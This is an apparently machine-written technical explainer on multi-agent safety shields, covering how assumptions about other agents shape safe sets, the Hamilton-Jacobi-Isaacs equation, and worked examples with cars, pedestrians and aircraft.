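# Assumptions about other agents in multi-agent safety shields

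## Safety shields and why they must assume something about other agents

A safety shield is a component that checks each action an agent proposes, and replaces or forbids the action if it could lead to harm. The agent may be a drone, a robot arm or a self-driving car, and its controller is often a neural network that nobody can verify in full. Engineers leave the controller unchanged and build the shield separately, using a mathematical model of the situation and a precise statement of what must never happen. They then try to prove that no sequence of approved actions can lead to that outcome. Computer scientists mostly call this component a shield, while control engineers call a very similar one a safety filter. The shielded agent, which many papers call the "ego agent", is the agent whose actions the shield checks. An other agent is any agent in the same environment, human or machine, that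 the shield does not control.

A shield for a drone delivering a parcel between buildings receives the drone's current state (its position, speed and anything else that matters for safety) and a proposed action, such as "fly north". It checks whether the drone could still avoid the buildings after taking that action. If so, the shield lets the action through unchanged; otherwise it substitutes a fallback action, such as braking or landing. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen et al., 2026) describes the same parts in general terms: a monitor that tests the proposal, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe by itself, and an intervention scheme that overrides proposals that fail the test. Some schemes switch to the fallback only at the last possible moment, which leaves the agent the most freedom but can make the motion jerky. Others compute, at every cycle,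 the permitted action closest to the one proposed.

A shield can also act before the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described both arrangements for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. A shield in front of the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, which later authors call masking. A shield behind the agent corrects a proposed action if and only if it is unsafe. Masking leaves the final choice with the agent but requires checking many actions at once. Correction is easier to add to an existing agent, but it can interfere with learning because the reward then belongs to an action the agent did not choose. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the options on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Every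 version kept the system safe, and replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms. The two arrangements differ in learning speed and convenience, but both rely on the same check and therefore on the same assumptions.

Shields matter during training because a learning agent may try harmful actions as it explores, and in deployment because a trained policy can still fail in a situation it has not met. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 works offering hard safety guarantees, with applications including drones, driving, power systems and robot arms. Road vehicles now use similar safety layers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its generative driving model produces, and NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end AI driver with a parallel "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz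 CLA. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), such a layer needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the computation itself fails, as well as a correct check.

### The failure set and the safe set

To prove that harm will not occur, we must first define it. The failure set F contains every state in which the harm has already happened, such as one where two cars overlap or a drone is inside a wall.

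A shield has to look further ahead than the next step to keep the system out of F. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. The small race car in Wang and colleagues' running example drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and brakes at up to 1 metre per second squared, so it needs a little over a metre to slow from top speed to a crawl. If it is half a metre from the barrier and heading straight at it at top speed, it is still on the track, but neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash.

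The safe set S leaves such states out. It contains the states from which the shielded agent can avoid F forever, provided that any other agents keep within the limits the designer has assumed for them. From every state in S at least one action keeps the system in S, whatever the others do within those limits. A shield that starts in S and approves only actions of that kind therefore never runs out of permitted actions, and that simple induction carries most proofs in the field. (Engineers compute S by working backwards from F, one step at a time.)

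### Why checking the shielded agent's own action is not enough

For a drone alone in still air, the next state depends on the current state and on what the drone does. With a second agent present it depends on both:

x′ = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the joint state of all the agents, u is the shielded agent's action, w is the other agent's action, f is the law of motion and x′ is the resulting state. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the shielded agent is a robot car and the other agent is a human driver. The state x consists of two coordinates, a speed and a heading for each car, u and w each consist of a steering angle and an acceleration, and F contains every state in which the cars are closer than some fixed distance.

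The shield receives x and u as inputs, but not w, which the other agent has yet to choose. Suppose that in state x the proposal u leads into S if the other agent does w₁ and into F if it does w₂. A check that depends only on x and u returns the same verdict in both cases. Approving u lets the system enter F under w₂, while rejecting it blocks a harmless action under w₁. More computing power does not help, because w is not among the inputs.

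*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of why a shield must assume something about other agents. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The agents could be two cars at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge, with 1 for driving on and 0 for waiting. Whether one car can safely drive on depends on what the other car does.

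Sometimes no action passes the test. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, model a line of cars, each of which can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. They first tried to compute a separate shield for each car that only had to keep a safe distance to the car in front. No such shield exists for a car with another behind it. The car cannot stop the one behind from running into it, and that collision disables both, so it can no longer guarantee its distance to the car ahead. Letting it observe the gap behind does not help. They could compute the shields only by letting each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, an assumption that the shield of the car behind enforces.

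The best-known version of this argument comes from driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduced the driving model called responsibility-sensitive safety, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They give the example of a car on a highway with other cars on every side. Any of these cars could swerve or brake into the central car, which has no gap to escape through, so none of its actions is absolutely safe. They argue that a shield could keep the car from getting boxed in only by keeping it off the road, since every highway with more than two lanes produces this situation sooner or later, and forbidding it "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

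This argument seems convincing for dense traffic, but it depends on there being no room, so it doesn't refute planning for the worst in general. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, demonstrates a shield for a delivery drone that shares a grid with a second drone, which is modeled as actively trying to collide with it. A shield exists in this case because the grid leaves the delivery drone enough space to keep away. The shielded learner never crashed during training and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed.

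Designers can also change the definition of harm. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by another agent does not count as a violation. This has much the same effect as assuming that the other agent will not cause the collision, because either way the proof no longer covers it.

### The conditional guarantee and its two errors

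The designer therefore has to say which actions of the other agent the shield will take into account. Write W(x) for the assumed action set, the actions the other agent might take in state x according to that assumption. The shield approves u only if f(x, u, w) lies in S for every w in W(x). The result is a conditional guarantee:

If the system starts in S, and w lies in W(x) at every step, then the system never enters F.

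Nearly all guarantees for shields among other agents have this conditional form, sometimes with a probability attached, and they depend heavily on what the "if" assumes. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) expresses six existing definitions of safe driving in one mathematical framework. The definitions differ largely in which actions they allow the two cars and whether they treat the other car as hostile. In a merging example, the paper limits the merging car's speed and gives the car already in the lane a smaller range of steering and acceleration, on the grounds that it is not the one that should yield. These changes substantially moved the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

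Enlarging W can only shrink S or leave it unchanged, because a policy that avoids harm against a set of behaviours also avoids it against any subset of it. A designer can therefore err by making W either too small or too large.

If W is too large, the shield blocks actions that would have been safe given how others actually behave. This is usually called overconservatism. On the bridge, a car that allows for everything the other might do can never drive on. If both cars carry such shields, they wait forever, even though one could safely cross while the other waits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the limiting case for a car that follows another. If the following car assumes that the car in front can brake infinitely hard, it has to treat that car as though it were already standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible.

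If W is too small, the other agent may do something outside it, and then the proof no longer applies. Harm doesn't necessarily follow. If the car in front brakes harder than the assumed limit, the car behind may still stop in time, through luck or because the gap happened to be large. The error can be impossible to see beforehand because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the following car cannot know exactly how hard the car in front is able to brake.

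Both errors can occur in the same assumption, because W is a set and can be too large in one respect and too small in another. An assumption that allows for sudden U-turns on a motorway but not for emergency braking would make a car overly cautious and still leave it unprotected when another car brakes hard.

### Three kinds of assumption

A worst-case assumption puts into W every action of which the other agent is physically capable, including the most harmful. This requires no prediction of what the other agent will do, and the guarantee holds even if that agent is malicious or makes mistakes, as long as the assumed physical limits are right. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) proposes a filter of this type for groups of agents that do not know one another's inputs. Each filter evaluates its safety condition at the least favourable combination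 of the others' actions. The paper acknowledges that this might be considered overly conservative, but argues that the effect should matter only close to unsafe states. That seems a fair reply for agents with space around them, but a much weaker one for a car in heavy traffic, which is close to unsafe states for most of its journey. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) likewise warns that designing for worst-case disturbances can produce excessively conservative solutions.

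A forecast-based assumption is that the other agent will do roughly what a learned or fitted model predicts, within a stated error. W, taken from that model, then covers the likely manoeuvres instead of all possible ones, and the guarantee usually becomes probabilistic. This can improve performance considerably. In a second demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind in each grid cell has a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk of a crash over the next 20 steps sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward, but with more violations. People are harder to forecast than wind, and Inala and colleagues observe that they may behave differently in a laboratory than on a street, that a behaviour missing from the training data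 may be missing from the model, and that even the best learned models make errors.

Under a rule-following assumption, W contains only what known rules or limits permit, and the shield need not protect against those who break them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take their rules from the duty of care in tort law, which requires only reasonable care. Human drivers appear to reason similarly. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a computational model of how drivers avoid crashes, includes the expectation that oncoming cars will stay in their lane, which it treats as necessary for fluent driving. Once another car visibly breaks a norm, the model stops relying on norms and allows for everything that car could physically do. Inala and colleagues adopt a looser rule for their robot car, under which the human may do anything most of the time but takes some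 evasive action, such as braking, when safety requires it. They call the resulting guarantee "safety modulo fault" and hold the controller's designer responsible for choosing an assumption that reasonable drivers satisfy.

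## How an assumption about another agent enters the safety calculation

Engineers use the assumed action set W(x) to compute the safe set S, and the shield later uses W(x) again in its final check on a proposed action.

### The safety recursion

The calculation replaces the yes-or-no question of harm with a number. The margin function g(x) is negative if x is in the failure set F, and zero or positive otherwise. For two cars it could be the gap between their bodies minus the smallest gap the designer accepts. The safety value V is a function that satisfies

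V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w in W(x) of V(f(x, u, w)) }

As before, x is the joint state, u is the shielded agent's action, w is the other agent's action, and f gives the next state. V(x) is the smallest margin from x onwards if the shielded agent acts as well as it can and the other agent does as much damage as W allows. S is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0.

For a given action u, the minimum over w picks the other agent's most harmful reply. The maximum over u then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the present and future values, so a state in which the cars already overlap has a negative value whatever happens afterwards.

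V appears on both sides, so engineers compute it in rounds. They start with V = g, which looks no steps ahead, and put it into the right-hand side. The result is the margin that the shielded agent can guarantee now and one step later, and each further round adds another step. The values can only fall from one round to the next, and once they stop changing they cover the whole future. Wang and colleagues note that they do settle for many systems, since an agent that has had enough time to steer away from danger rarely gains from having more. (The continuous-time version is a differential equation, which the next section covers.)

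Engineers call this recursion the Isaacs equation. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated four-legged robot, where w stands for outside disturbances and model errors. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) applies it to a car that meets a person crossing the road. The equation is the same in both cases, so anything specific to another agent must enter through W or through how the equation handles w.

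The shield checks that V(f(x, u, w)) ≥ 0 for every w in W(x). V also determines the fallback action, which in Oh and colleagues' version is the u with the highest worst-case value.

### Three choices inside the recursion

The recursion contains three choices about the other agent: which actions w may take, whether the other agent works against safety or for it, and which agent moves knowing the other's move. The six definitions of safe driving that Leung and colleagues compared correspond to different settings of these choices. Designers can also vary g, for example to count a head-on collision as worse than other kinds, but that choice concerns harm rather than the other agent.

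W(x), the set of actions w that the other agent may take, can contain every physically possible action or only some of them. Hu assumes that a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction along one axis, while a Segway rider can reach 8 m/s but only in one direction. Neither set contains the other, so a car that cannot tell a pedestrian from a Segway rider has to allow for both sets.

The minimum over w treats the other agent as an opponent. Replacing it with a maximum assumes that the other agent will help. S then contains every state from which the two agents could avoid harm together, but the guarantee holds only if the other agent cooperates. If W(x) contains a single action, the minimum and the maximum are equal.

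Suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a narrow corridor, each moves to one side, and they collide if they pick the same side. The robot can always avoid a collision by taking the free side if it moves second, but not if the person moves second and wants to collide. In the recursion, the maximum over u is outside the minimum over w, so the other agent moves second and can react to u. Oh and colleagues call this an "informational advantage" for the opposing side. This is the cautious order, and it fits a shield because the shield has to approve u before it can observe w.

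Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that the order does not matter in continuous time if the two inputs affect the motion separately. Two cars with their own steering and brakes normally meet that condition. The order can still matter for a shield that decides in steps, as in the corridor, and it also matters if one agent's move limits what the other may do. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) uses the reverse order. The other car acts first and must leave the shielded car at least one acceptable action, and the shielded car is then responsible for taking it.

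With the same action sets and time horizon, these settings can be ordered from strictest to most permissive: a minimum for both agents, the recursion above, the same recursion with the shielded agent moving second, and a maximum for both. Each setting counts at least as many states as safe as the one before it.

The safety calculation also depends on whether the shielded agent can use later observations. The recursion lets it observe each new state before it acts again, whereas some planners commit to a whole path that avoids everywhere the other agents could reach. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues that committing to such a path is needlessly conservative, because later observations will allow a more targeted response. It makes an exception for a car whose sensors fail after it has planned its path. That car cannot respond to anything, so it needs a path that is safe without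 further observation.

### Six definitions of safe driving as settings of the choices

The table gives Leung and colleagues' settings for each definition. Most of the definitions were devised without this framework in mind. "Max–min" is the order in the recursion above, and "min–min" means the calculation searches for a collision using both agents' actions.

| Definition | Shielded agent's actions | Other agent's assumed actions | Calculation | A state is unsafe if |
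|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Anything physically possible | Anything physically possible | Max–min | The other agent can force a collision despite the best avoidance |
| Intersecting forward reachable sets | Anything physically possible | Anything physically possible | Min–min | Some pair of possible motions collides |
| Safety Force Field | Only procedures that end in a stop | Only procedures that end in a stop | Min–min | Some pair of stopping procedures collides |
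| Responsibility-sensitive safety | One fixed deceleration in each direction | One fixed deceleration in each direction | No game | The cars collide, lengthwise and sideways, when both brake at those rates |
| Contingency stopping | Anything that brings it to a standstill | Its current motion, or another behaviour the designer assumes | Depends on the assumed behaviour | The shielded agent cannot stop without a collision |
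| Constant motion | Its current speed and steering | Its current speed and steering | No game | The agents collide if neither changes anything |

The first two rows use the same action sets and differ only in the shielded agent's role. A forward reachable set contains every state an agent could get to by a given time. If two such sets do not intersect, the agents cannot collide even if both try to, which is a far stronger requirement than being able to avoid a collision. The sets keep growing with time and soon overlap on a busy road, so some designers limit how far ahead they compute them. The method is attractive because its computation can scale better with the number of state variables. According to Wang and colleagues, it grows polynomially for some common ways of representing the sets, while the computation needed to solve for V on a grid grows exponentially.

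A shield can test the shielded agent's planned motion instead of every motion it could make. *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (2026) does this for a team of robots. Its filter tries the proposed control at full strength, then at 80%, 60% and so on down to zero, until the predicted path stays outside every region a neighbour could occupy. Those regions are rectangles or discs, depending on how the neighbour moves, and the filter enlarges them to allow for the robots' size.

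NVIDIA's Safety Force Field narrows the action sets instead. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines a car's safety procedure as braking at least as hard as a set schedule until it stops. The car's "claimed set" is the space and time it might occupy if it brakes anywhere between that schedule and as hard as possible. Every driver has to begin the procedure, or do something at least as good, before two claimed sets intersect. A claimed set does not grow while its car carries out the procedure, so if everyone complies, the sets never intersect and no collision occurs. The system mostly assumes that others follow this rule, but it can assume the worst case for an inattentive pedestrian by defining the pedestrian's "procedure" as running in any direction at full speed.

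The single action in the row for responsibility-sensitive safety represents a range of possible actions. In the original definition, the car in front may brake at any rate up to a limit, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the following distance safe by considering the hardest braking within that limit. Leung and colleagues also leave out the response time, during which the original definition lets the following car accelerate before it brakes. Constant motion, by contrast, includes no uncertainty about the other agent. It is a forecast with an error margin of zero, so it is easy to compute, but the other agent can easily violate it.

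### Why a smaller assumed action set gives a larger safe set

Take two assumptions, with W₂(x) a subset of W₁(x) in every state, and let V₂ and V₁ be the corresponding safety values. Both calculations start from g, so V₂ ≥ V₁ holds at the start. Suppose it holds after some number of rounds. Then for every x and u,

min over w in W₂(x) of V₂(f(x, u, w))
≥ min over w in W₂(x) of V₁(f(x, u, w))
≥ min over w in W₁(x) of V₁(f(x, u, w))

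The first inequality holds because V₂ ≥ V₁, and the second because adding actions to a set cannot raise its minimum. Taking the maximum over u and then the minimum with g(x) preserves the inequality. So V₂ ≥ V₁ holds after every round, and in the limit. Any state with V₁(x) ≥ 0 also has V₂(x) ≥ 0, which means that S₁ is contained in S₂. ∎

The proof depends on the other agent being an opponent. If the recursion instead takes a maximum over the other agent's action w, a smaller set of possible actions contains fewer helpful ones, so S cannot grow.

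The larger safe set comes with a narrower guarantee, because the shield may now enter states in which an action by the other agent in W₁ but outside W₂ would be fatal. In Hu's simulations, the car's shield narrowed W according to what the car inferred about a person crossing, who followed a policy trained to cause failures. The person acted outside the narrowed set in 475 of 20,000 trials, and 338 of those (71%) ended in a collision or with the car off the road. Of the other 19,525 trials, 100 (about 0.5%) ended that way. Cases that are hard to infer may also be hard to handle, which could explain part of the gap.

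Fisac and colleagues proved a more refined version of the result for continuous time. A set that the shielded agent can stay in under W₁ remains one under W₂ provided that W₂ is the smaller set on its boundary. What happens in the interior is irrelevant, because a continuous motion has to cross the boundary to get out. A designer can therefore be wrong about the other agent in states far from danger without losing the guarantee, as long as the assumption is right wherever the fallback has to act. (In discrete time a single step can jump across the boundary, so the assumption has to hold in every state from which that can happen.)

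### A car and a pedestrian under three assumptions

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m, so it must start braking at least 10 m before the crossing to stop in time. If it drives on from that point, it must travel 10 m plus its own length of 5 m before its rear clears the crossing, which takes 1.5 s. This illustrative example treats the crossing as a line and assumes that the pedestrian moves only along it and that the car reacts instantly and never exceeds 10 m/s.

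Under a worst-case assumption, the pedestrian may run towards the car's path at any speed up to a physical limit, here 2.5 m/s. In 1.5 s the pedestrian could cover 3.75 m, so the car must slow for anyone within 3.75 m of its path, whichever way they are facing and whatever the lights show. Pavements are usually closer to the traffic than that, so in a busy street the car would brake at almost every crossing. Driving slowly all the time doesn't solve the problem. At 5 m/s the car stops in 2.5 m, but it needs 7.5 m to clear the crossing, which at half the speed again takes 1.5 s.

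Now suppose that a model forecasts that the pedestrian will stay where they are, with an error margin of 0.9 m over the next 1.5 s. A later section explains how to compute such a margin. The car has to slow only for people within 0.9 m of its path, so it can pass someone standing 2 m away without slowing. The safety guarantee holds as often as pedestrians stay within the margin.

The rule-following version assumes that pedestrians wait at a red light. While their light is red, W contains no action that takes them into the car's path, so the distance is zero and the car may pass someone standing right at the edge. According to *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, a planner that relies on assumptions based on traffic law cannot guarantee that the car will not collide, only that it will not be at fault.

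The three sets are nested, and so are the safe sets. Suppose the car is 9 m from the crossing at full speed and the pedestrian is 2 m from the car's path. The car can no longer stop in time and needs 1.4 s to get clear, during which the pedestrian could run 3.5 m. This state is therefore outside S under the worst-case assumption but inside it under the other two.

If the car is relying on the red light and a person at the edge walks into its path when it is 5 m from the crossing, it brakes fully but still reaches the crossing about 0.6 s later at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 5) ≈ 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h. The same could happen to a car relying on the forecast if a person standing 1 m from its path starts running, because they would reach the path in only 0.4 s. In both cases, a car with the worst-case shield would have started braking 5 m earlier and stopped at the line. That shield can fail too, because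 many people can run faster than the 2.5 m/s it assumes. Someone who starts 5 m from the path and runs at 4 m/s gets there in 1.25 s, while the car is still on the crossing.

Nistér and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which a pedestrian steps out against a red light so suddenly that a collision is inevitable. Their Safety Force Field requires the car to brake regardless of who had priority. It handles right of way in a separate layer of the software, partly so that basic collision avoidance never depends on detecting a traffic light's state correctly.

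## Other agents as adversaries: Hamilton–Jacobi reachability games

Under the worst-case assumption, a shield treats the other agent as an opponent that wants a collision and can take any physically possible action to cause one. Rufus Isaacs studied such contests at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, calculating the positions from which a pursuer can catch an evader when both move continuously. A shield needs the remaining positions, from which the evader can always escape. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) shows how to compute them on a grid for vehicles with nonlinear motion, and later work on shields builds on its equation.

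### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

In continuous time the law of motion gives a rate of change instead of a next state, ẋ = f(x, u, w), and the safety value gets a second argument. For t ≤ 0, V(x, t) is the smallest margin that the shielded agent can guarantee over the next |t| seconds, starting from x. It satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, H } = 0, where H = max over u of min over w in W(x) of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

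with the boundary condition V(x, 0) = g(x).

The gradient ∇V lists the slopes of V along each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The shielded agent chooses u to make this rate as high as possible, and the other agent chooses w to make it as low as possible. Under the boundary condition, the guaranteed margin V equals the present margin g when no time is left. The computer works backwards from there, adding δ · min{0, H} to V at every grid point to look ahead a further δ seconds. The unsafe set, where V is negative, starts as the failure set F and grows. It usually stops growing eventually. From then on, V depends only on x, and the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set S.

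Without the minimum with 0, V would record only the margin at the end of the period, and an evader that drove into the collision set and out the other side before then would count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues prevent this by giving the pursuer an extra input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies f. The pursuer can set it to 0 to freeze the motion as soon as a collision happens. The smallest product of H and such a number is H if H is negative and 0 otherwise, which is min{0, H}. The extra input gives the pursuer no other advantage, because a slowed or frozen motion visits only states that the original motion would have visited.

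V often has kinks, for example at states where a left turn and a right turn are equally good, and it has no slope there. The proof therefore uses the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that is unique and continuous even at the kinks. Continuity also makes V more useful in practice than the time the pursuer needs to make a capture, which some older methods computed. That time can jump at the edge of the unsafe set and is constant everywhere outside it, so it doesn't help a shield in states that are still safe.

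### What the opponent may know

In the discrete recursion, the other agent moves second. Continuous time has no turns, so a reply needs a precise definition. Mitchell and colleagues use non-anticipative strategies. Such a strategy is a rule γ that maps the shielded agent's input signal u(·) to an input signal for the opponent, with the requirement that if two signals u(·) and û(·) agree up to time s, γ's responses to them also agree up to time s. The opponent can therefore respond to the shielded agent's past and current inputs but not its future ones. A state is unsafe if the opponent has such a strategy that leads to a collision whatever the shielded agent does.

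If both sides had to fix their whole plan in advance, the model would not fit vehicles that react to each other. An opponent that knew the shielded agent's entire future plan would be unrealistically strong. The most faithful model would let both sides react only to the current state, but it does not easily lead to a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Mitchell and colleagues had to favour one side slightly and chose the pursuer, because that can only enlarge the unsafe set. This reduces performance somewhat but preserves the safety guarantee. The pursuer's advantage is small, and Fisac and colleagues pointed out that it disappears when each agent's input affects the motion separately. Otherwise, the unsafe set becomes "slightly more conservative", as CMU Intent Lab puts it.

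Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, give the advantage to the controller instead. They also require the system to reach a target set, avoiding a forbidden set on the way, which rules out safe but useless solutions such as a car that stays parked. They describe the target by a function l that is zero or negative inside it, and the forbidden set by a function h that is positive inside it. Their V is the larger of l at the final time T and the highest value of h along the way, so low values are good and the boundary condition is V(x, T) = max{l(x), h(x)}.

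In one application of the method, two simulated Airbus A320s must each pass through an assigned window in space and time while keeping apart. The adversary is the wind, at up to 12 m/s, rather than the other aircraft. The method computes the sets for both aircraft in parallel and removes the states where the two might come too close. Letting the controller react to the wind makes no difference here, because the wind just adds to the aircraft's velocity. The guarantee holds for any wind within the limit, provided that both pilots cooperate. Many papers on "adversarial" safety likewise give guarantees that do not cover a hostile agent unless its actions are part of w.

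### Two aircraft

In the main example of Mitchell and colleagues, the other aircraft is the adversary. Both aircraft fly at fixed speeds and the same altitude, and each controls only how fast it turns. Describing both takes six numbers, but only their relative position and heading matter for a collision, so three are enough. Put the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis, and let p and q be the pursuer's coordinates and ψ its relative heading. Then

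ṗ = −v₁ + v₂ cos ψ + u q
q̇ = v₂ sin ψ − u p
ψ̇ = w − u

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the evader and the pursuer, and u and w are their turn rates. The terms containing u appear because the coordinates turn with the evader. The margin function is g = √(p² + q²) − R, where R is the required separation, which is five nautical miles for high-altitude traffic.

The best moves follow from the three slopes of V, written V_p, V_q and V_ψ. In H, the evader's turn rate u is multiplied by V_p q − V_q p − V_ψ, and the pursuer's turn rate w is multiplied by V_ψ. The evader wants H to be large, so it turns as hard as it can in the direction that makes its term positive, while the pursuer turns as hard as it can in the direction that makes its term negative. This removes the need to search over turn rates at each grid point.

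The unsafe set extends many miles in front of the evader but hardly at all behind it, because an aircraft always moves forward. Isaacs's theory provides an exact solution when the two vehicles are identical, so Mitchell and colleagues could check their program against about 240,000 points on the true boundary. The average error was less than 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. Because the error can go in either direction, the computed set is only a very good approximation, and a designer who wants a proof of safety has to add a margin for the error.

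They then tested the method on recorded air traffic over northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft they played the game twice, once with each aircraft as the evader, and reported a conflict if either was inside the other's unsafe set. In one case a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the unsafe set of a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco. According to the records, the controller resolved the conflict by telling the second flight to descend. In about 1,600 cases the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which is few for a method that assumes the other pilot is trying to collide. But airliners at high altitude are far apart and turn slowly, and the program only had to raise an alarm, while a shield would have to take over the controls.

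### From the value function to allowed actions and a fallback

Once V has converged, it determines everything the shield does. Where V is positive, the agent may briefly take any action, because the state changes continuously. At the edge of the safe set, where V = 0, the shield allows only actions u for which ∇V · f(x, u, w) ≥ 0 for every w in W(x), so no response w can push V below zero. The fallback action is the u that maximizes the minimum of ∇V · f(x, u, w) over w in W(x).

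*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) derives the full set of allowed actions and builds three shields from it. The simplest is the last-moment scheme, which engineers call least restrictive and which applies the fallback only when V reaches zero. It is jerky because the fallback is usually full lock or full braking, as in the aircraft game. A smoother version also waits until V reaches zero, but then applies the allowed action closest to the one the agent proposed.

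Another version acts earlier and more gently. It requires, in every state, that

∇V · f(x, u, w) ≥ −γ V(x) for every w in W(x)

so the guaranteed margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. (Control engineers know this as a control barrier function condition.) If V is exact and smooth, any γ ≥ 0 preserves the guarantee, and a designer can choose γ after computing V. A large γ makes the shield act late, while γ = 0 would not allow the margin to shrink at all. In a simulated rocket landing, which uses the same theory with the goal of reaching a target, the total cost in energy and distance was lowest at about γ = 1 and higher on either side.

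### A follower and a leader, solved by hand

A small game shows the whole calculation without differential equations. Two cars drive on a single-lane road divided into cells. In each step the follower first changes its speed by at most 1, up to a top speed of 4, and then moves that many cells. The leader moves w cells. The gap is the number of empty cells between them, so

new gap = gap − new speed + w

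and a negative gap is a collision.

If the leader may stand still in any step, the worst reply is always w = 0. A follower at speed 3 can slow to 2 and move 2 cells, slow to 1 and move 1 cell, and then stop, so it needs a gap of 2 + 1 = 3. If the leader always advances at least 1 cell, the gap shrinks by at most 1 in the first step and not at all in the second, so a gap of 1 is enough.

The recursion from the previous section finds these numbers without assuming that braking is best. With no lookahead, any gap of 0 or more is acceptable. In each later round, the required gap at a given speed is the distance the follower covers in the next step after braking, plus the gap required at the lower speed in the previous round.

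| Speed | Gap needed, 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 3 or more steps ahead | If the leader always advances at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

V is the actual gap minus the gap needed. The values settle after three rounds. A follower with a shorter horizon would accept a gap of 2 at speed 3 and detect one step later that it can no longer stop in time.

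The shield allows an action if, whatever the leader does, the new gap is at least the gap needed at the new speed. At speed 3, this gives the following limits.

| Proposed action at speed 3 | Smallest gap if the leader may stand still | Smallest gap if the leader always advances at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hold 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Accelerate to 4 | 10 | 6 |

With a gap of 5, the worst-case shield requires braking, while the other shield lets the follower hold its speed. Both shields fall back on braking because it leaves the largest margin. A follower that relies on the leader to keep moving and brakes to a speed of 2 at a gap of 1 will collide with the leader in that same step if the leader stands still.

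This is an example of what computer scientists call a two-player safety game, and computing a shield from one is called shield synthesis. Alshiekh and colleagues obtained their shields in this way. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the calculation needs no margins, only sets. Let S₀ contain every state outside F, and then repeat

Sₖ₊₁ = the states x in Sₖ with some action u such that f(x, u, w) is in Sₖ for every w in W(x)

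until nothing changes. Every round but the last removes at least one state, so the procedure must end. What remains is the safe set, and the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system inside it. If the starting state is no longer there, no shield can exist under this assumption. Designers can also include rules about sequences of events, such as a limit on how long a robot may block a doorway, by adding a memory of past events to the state.

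The answer is exact for the finite model, without the approximation error that comes from putting a grid over a continuous problem. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions, which can be enormous. On a board of 10 by 10 squares, three agents have a million joint positions and five have ten billion.

### Several opponents

The game extends directly to several other agents by letting w contain all their actions. The minimum over w then ranges over every combination of those actions, so the guarantee holds even if the agents coordinate perfectly to trap the shielded agent. Adding another agent can only shrink the safe set or leave it unchanged.

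Solving the joint game takes a lot of computation, so engineers often solve a separate game against each other agent and allow an action only if it passes the check from every game. If the other agents are all of the same type, one precomputed V works for all of them. Mitchell and colleagues checked air traffic this way. The method can fail because an agent may be able to escape each opponent separately but have no single action that lets it escape them all.

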